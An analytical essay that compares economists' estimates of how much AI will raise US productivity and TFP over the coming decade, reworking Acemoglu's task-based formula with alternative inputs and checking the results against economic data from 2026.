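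Such improvements appear to have mattered a great deal in the past. Jones and Tonetti reason that if machines improve gradually, a firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine costs the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves much faster than a person would. In the US industries they studied, machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. They estimate that if private business had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been almost no TFP growth up to 2023, even with the existing machines still improving.

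Acemoglu gives each affected task the same 27% saving. If AI instead took over all these tasks at the start of the decade, saving nothing at first, and its cost then fell by 5% a year, the labour cost saving after ten years would be 40% and the TFP gain 0.98%. If firms switched gradually over the decade, the average saving would be only about 22% and the gain 0.54%, close to Acemoglu's figure. If the cost fell by 30% a year, the gain with gradual switching would be 1.8%. The gain can't exceed about 2.5% in this formula, because that is the share of GDP paid for the affected labour.

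That limit does not apply to tasks that machines already did before AI. If AI made such tasks 5% cheaper and they accounted for 20% of GDP, TFP would rise by 1%, more than Acemoglu's whole estimate. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why this channel can't be dismissed just because different tasks are exposed to chatbots and robots.

Jones and Tonetti do not expect rapid growth to follow, though. In their simulation, which also lets automation speed up research, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be if growth had stayed constant, and 19% higher in 2060. Growth accelerates slowly because the tasks people still do limit how much automating the others raises output, as happens when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. The 4% covers about 20 years and leaves out the automation needed to keep growth at its usual rate, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.66%.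 The numbers are also very preliminary, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much work each industry had automated.

### Faster science

Acemoglu mentions AI's success in predicting protein shapes and finding new crystal structures, but expects no large-scale advances within the decade. This already looks too cautious as a forecast about research, since by late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

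The estimate may still hold up as a forecast of GDP. A proof adds almost nothing to output until somebody uses it in a product, and a new drug has to pass years of trials before doctors can prescribe it. Earlier technologies also took a long time to affect the whole economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, note that steam engine production reached 4% of GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared.

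Bontadini and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to take effect faster. Software production already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies, and knowledge production as a whole, including research, design and marketing, accounts for 10% to 15%. If AI makes this work more productive, the rest of the economy gets better software and designs, in addition to any time the researchers save. In their central estimate, AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth.

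They base this partly on recent US labour productivity growth, which rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the increase to software and the research behind it. But most of the later period came before ChatGPT, and the figures include ordinary software as well as AI. The figures show that better software can raise growth within a decade, but not how much of the rise came from AI.

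The delay will therefore vary between fields. A better algorithm can reach users in a software update within weeks, while a new material may require building a factory first. Acemoglu's ten-year period ends around 2034, so discoveries made in 2026 have about eight years to affect his total. That is long enough for many advances in software but short for most new drugs.

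## Running the formula with other inputs and checking it against the economy

A month after Acemoglu's working paper appeared, the French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula. Their result was ten times as large:

**0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years**

This comes to 0.68 percentage points a year. Their printed equation has an extra factor of 10, which only changes the units. Multiplying by 100 turns the product into a percentage, and dividing by ten years gives the annual gain.

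The MIT Stone Center, where Acemoglu works, breaks down the gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's by input in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Their exposed share is 3.0 times his, their profitable share 2.2 times, their labour cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times. The first two ratios multiply to about 6.5, so the disagreement is mostly about how much work AI will affect and less about how much it will cut labour costs on that work.

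### The evidence for the larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities a job requires instead of rating its tasks one by one. This is a looser test. A lawyer's job needs reading and reasoning, which AI can do, but AI may not be able to halve the time most of a lawyer's tasks take. The two task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite put the share at 18.5% and 19.9%. Aghion and Bunel also assume that the share of GDP is similar to the 60%, which doesn't itself measure a share of GDP.

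But Acemoglu's 20% looks too low because of how he read the index behind it. Arnon traces the figure to the index by Eloundou and colleagues in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a 2025 study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The index sorts tasks into five categories, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that AI could do between 50% and 90% of the task. Acemoglu read it as exactly 50%, so his cutoff removed the whole category and left only tasks of which AI could do at least 90%. Arnon puts the category back, gives more weight to the one above it, and gets 40%. That change alone would double Acemoglu's estimate to 1.3%.

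Arnon keeps the 23% profitable share, lets the labour cost saving rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and adds an adoption path based on earlier technologies. He projects that AI will make US TFP and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

Aghion and Bunel object that the 23% profitable share assumes AI will get no cheaper for a decade. They use 50%, roughly what Svanberg and colleagues project after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year. But the 22% is an estimate of how fast the price of computing has fallen, and computing prices made little difference to the vision results. For chatbots, 50% is easier to defend, and it is close to the 49% that Svanberg and colleagues found for their cheapest single-firm system.

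Aghion and Bunel put the labour cost saving at 40%, the average of 56% for programming, 40% for writing and 25% for customer support. The 25% is the gain that support agents reached after about three months with the assistant, which seems a fair choice for a ten-year forecast. It measures extra output per hour, equivalent to a 20% saving in time, but correcting this lowers the average only to 39%. Including the programming experiment is harder to justify, since later studies of programmers found smaller gains.

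The last difference comes from a revision to Acemoglu's paper rather than a disagreement. Aghion and Bunel attribute the 0.57 labour share to Acemoglu, and it fits his April 2024 draft, before he lowered the share to 0.535.

Combining Arnon's 40% and Aghion and Bunel's 50% with Acemoglu's other two inputs gives 2.9% over ten years. These two best-supported corrections raise his estimate more than fourfold, but it is still less than half of Aghion and Bunel's. They treat their own figure of 0.68 points a year as the middle of a wide range, from 0.07 to 1.24.

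They also estimated AI's effect without the formula, by comparing it with earlier technologies. Labour productivity grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in Europe in the 1920s, as factories adopted electricity, than it had before the First World War. In the United States, it grew 0.8 points a year faster in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread, than in the decade before. If AI matches these episodes, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. Gains of that size have happened before, but whether AI will match electricity is the question in dispute.

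### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model around a version of the formula. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They describe three scenarios for the start of 2030 without assigning probabilities. The table uses the Stone Center's comparison, with their savings converted from logarithms to plain percentages.

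| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Profitable share (for Korinek, share of exposed work done with AI) | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Total TFP gain** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **0.7%** | **3.1%** | **13.4%** |
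| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Percentage points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Multiplying the percentages in the last column gives 9.9%, not 13.4%. Most of the difference arises because Korinek and colleagues also count the extra output people buy when a task gets cheaper.

The second row also measures something slightly different for Korinek and colleagues. They count only work that people actually do with AI, while Acemoglu's 23% includes tasks that would be profitable to hand to AI but that firms have not yet handed over. Even so, their modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total in six years.

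The values for 2030 are assumptions. To compare them with public expectations, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median answers, which are opinions rather than measurements of productivity, led to results close to the substantial scenario. Answers varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

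Anthropic researchers Tamkin and McCrory (2025) also used conversations with Claude to estimate a much higher saving on each task, equivalent to about 80%. The estimate covers tasks that people were already bringing to Claude in 2025 and is not a forecast. In Acemoglu's formula, it would give a TFP gain of 2.0% over ten years. Korinek and colleagues start from gains about a quarter as large (in logarithms) because they rely on field trials and results from leading firms.

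The estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is closer to the substantial scenario. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that OECD economists estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. They assume a saving of 30% per task, barely more than Acemoglu's 27%, so here too the gap between the estimates must come mainly from something other than the savings per task.

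Cunningham also lists an International Monetary Fund study that applied Acemoglu's formula to Europe and found a gain of about 1% over five years. The formula doesn't set a time period, and the economists chose five years because they thought the formula would miss the larger changes AI might bring later.

### How a rerun can go wrong

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gets a gain of about 20% over ten years from Acemoglu's formula. The estimate is based on a good experiment, in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own line of work, either without AI or with one of 13 language models chosen at random. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Each task had a fixed base pay, and people with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, so they were working about 1.8 times as fast. Newer models helped more, with each year of model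 progress cutting the time per task by about 8%.

Merali projects this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade. Workers would then be 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive as people without AI, a gain of 175%. With that gain, the formula gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%.

The formula takes a cost saving as its input, and no cost can fall by 175%. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive does each task in 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% instead lowers the result to 7.2%.

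Merali also leaves out the profitable share, arguing that a language model costs very little to run compared with a professional's wage. This is a fair criticism of the 23%, but omitting the share effectively sets it at 100%, which assumes that every firm would use AI for every exposed task.

| Merali's calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| With a 64% saving instead of a 175% gain | 7.2% |
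| Also with a profitable share of 50% | 3.6% |
| Also with a profitable share of 23% | 1.7% |

Simply multiplying the inputs slightly understates the gain when the saving is this large. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the exact gain in the last row would be 2.1%. That is still about three times Acemoglu's estimate, so the experiment matters, but it doesn't support a gain anywhere near 20%.

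### Running the formula backwards

One can also start from a forecast and work out how much of the economy AI would have to affect. Acemoglu puts the overall cost saving from AI at 14.4%. If firms used AI for every exposed task, the productivity gain would be 20% × 14.4% = 2.9%. If they used it for every task in the economy, including manual work such as plumbing, the gain would be 14.4%.

At that saving, Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% requires AI to affect 47% of the economy. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies a labour productivity gain of about 16% over ten years. Under Acemoglu's simpler rule for how much investment responds, the corresponding TFP gain would be about 9%, which would require AI to affect 63% of the economy. On the task-based measures, the share of work exposed to AI is far below that.

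Larger forecasts therefore need larger savings or one of the channels that Acemoglu leaves out. Larger savings could raise the estimate substantially. If AI did all the exposed work at no cost, the productivity gain would be 20% × 53.5% = 10.7%.

### Does the estimate freeze AI at its 2023 ability?

Merali objects, as do Aghion and Bunel, that Acemoglu measures what AI could do and what it cost around 2023, then uses those numbers for a whole decade. This is mostly right as a description of the inputs, but how much it matters depends on which input improves.

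Suppose only the saving improves, at Merali's rate. Acemoglu's 27% saving means a task takes 73% of its original time. If that time falls by 8% a year, it reaches 32% after ten years, a saving of 68%. The TFP gain is then 1.7%, which is 2.6 times Acemoglu's figure but still small, because AI still affects only 4.6% of the economy.

The objection is stronger for the other two inputs, because a more capable and cheaper AI is also worth using for more tasks. With an exposed share of 40%, a profitable share of 50% and the 68% saving, the gain is 7.3%, which is higher than Aghion and Bunel's estimate. I think this is the best case against the 0.66%, since it only requires three inputs to improve at once, without a new channel or an improbable value for any input.

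It depends on the 8% a year continuing and on people making use of it. In Merali's experiment, newer models brought no clear improvement on tasks that took several steps in other software. That result is probably out of date, because participants had only a plain chatbot and current systems can operate such software themselves. It is harder to dismiss the finding that, on the analytical tasks, people using AI scored about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they had, while the best models working alone scored above 6.

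Acemoglu still expects the effects of AI to appear slowly. In a July 2026 essay that appeared in Chinese on the business site Huxiu, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, he argues that AI is still far from reliable and versatile enough to automate whole jobs. He also points to speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from it for the next two decades because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. A working technology can therefore sit unused for a long time, but it is less clear that AI is following the same path, given how quickly people have taken it up.

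### What the economy shows so far

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence up to about June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found a surge of investment in data centres and their chips, rapid growth in the use of AI, and only a small effect on productivity. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think most of the causes predate generative AI.

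Investment in AI data centres provides little evidence for or against Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gains from firms using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if it never makes anyone more productive.

AI use is spreading but still limited. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% if firms are weighted by number of employees. By December 2026 about a quarter of businesses used it, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. These figures overstate how much work people do with AI, since a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

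The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is close to the average since 1947. Output per hour is labour productivity, so the figure includes the effect of all the new equipment.

It is not yet possible to determine from this evidence whether a small estimate or a large one is right. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects tasks making up 14% of the economy's work and that people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. With their figures for savings, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.38% so far. If Acemoglu's 0.66% arrived evenly over ten years, it would have reached about 0.13% by then. The difference is at most a quarter of a percent of GDP over two years. Productivity growth normally varies by more than that from year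 to year, and nobody can observe what growth would have been without AI.

The larger forecasts also imply a small effect in 2026. Arnon projects that AI will add only 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, before a peak of about 0.2 in the early 2030s. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the three scenarios hardly differ before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The data therefore fit the extreme scenario about as well as they fit Acemoglu's estimate. Carollo and colleagues have found little effect so far, but they still think it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects on productivity.

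### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed. Lichtenberg (2026), a June interview for Fortune titled *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, gives it as roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP up by 1% to 1.5%. The 0.55% is close to his published 0.53% and identical to the adjusted figure in his April 2024 draft. The decade still seems to start at the time of the interview, two years after the draft, which is a little odd.

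Acemoglu said in *MIT Technology Review* in May, according to Digital Today, that AI agents, which carry out a goal over many steps, are better suited to helping with particular tasks than to taking over whole jobs. He doubts that agents can move easily between about 30 different tasks, as an X-ray technician does. In the MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, he says it is "just a losing proposition" to market agents as replacements for people.

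This argument is stronger for employment than for productivity. Acemoglu's formula counts tasks, so AI that took over ten of the technician's 30 tasks would raise TFP even if the hospital still needed the technician. The estimate should be lower only if moving work back and forth between the person and the AI uses up much of the time saved.

Acemoglu also worries that AI companies are hiring economists and will steer research towards conclusions that suit them. That concern could apply to the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, although one of them is about as modest as his own estimate.

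In a post from that autumn, which Gans (2026) reprints in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". In the Fortune interview he said that the gains would be larger if AI let workers do things they could not do before, instead of only speeding up what they already do. One sign he is watching for is apps that an office worker can use as readily as Word or PowerPoint. Such apps would raise the profitable share in his formula.
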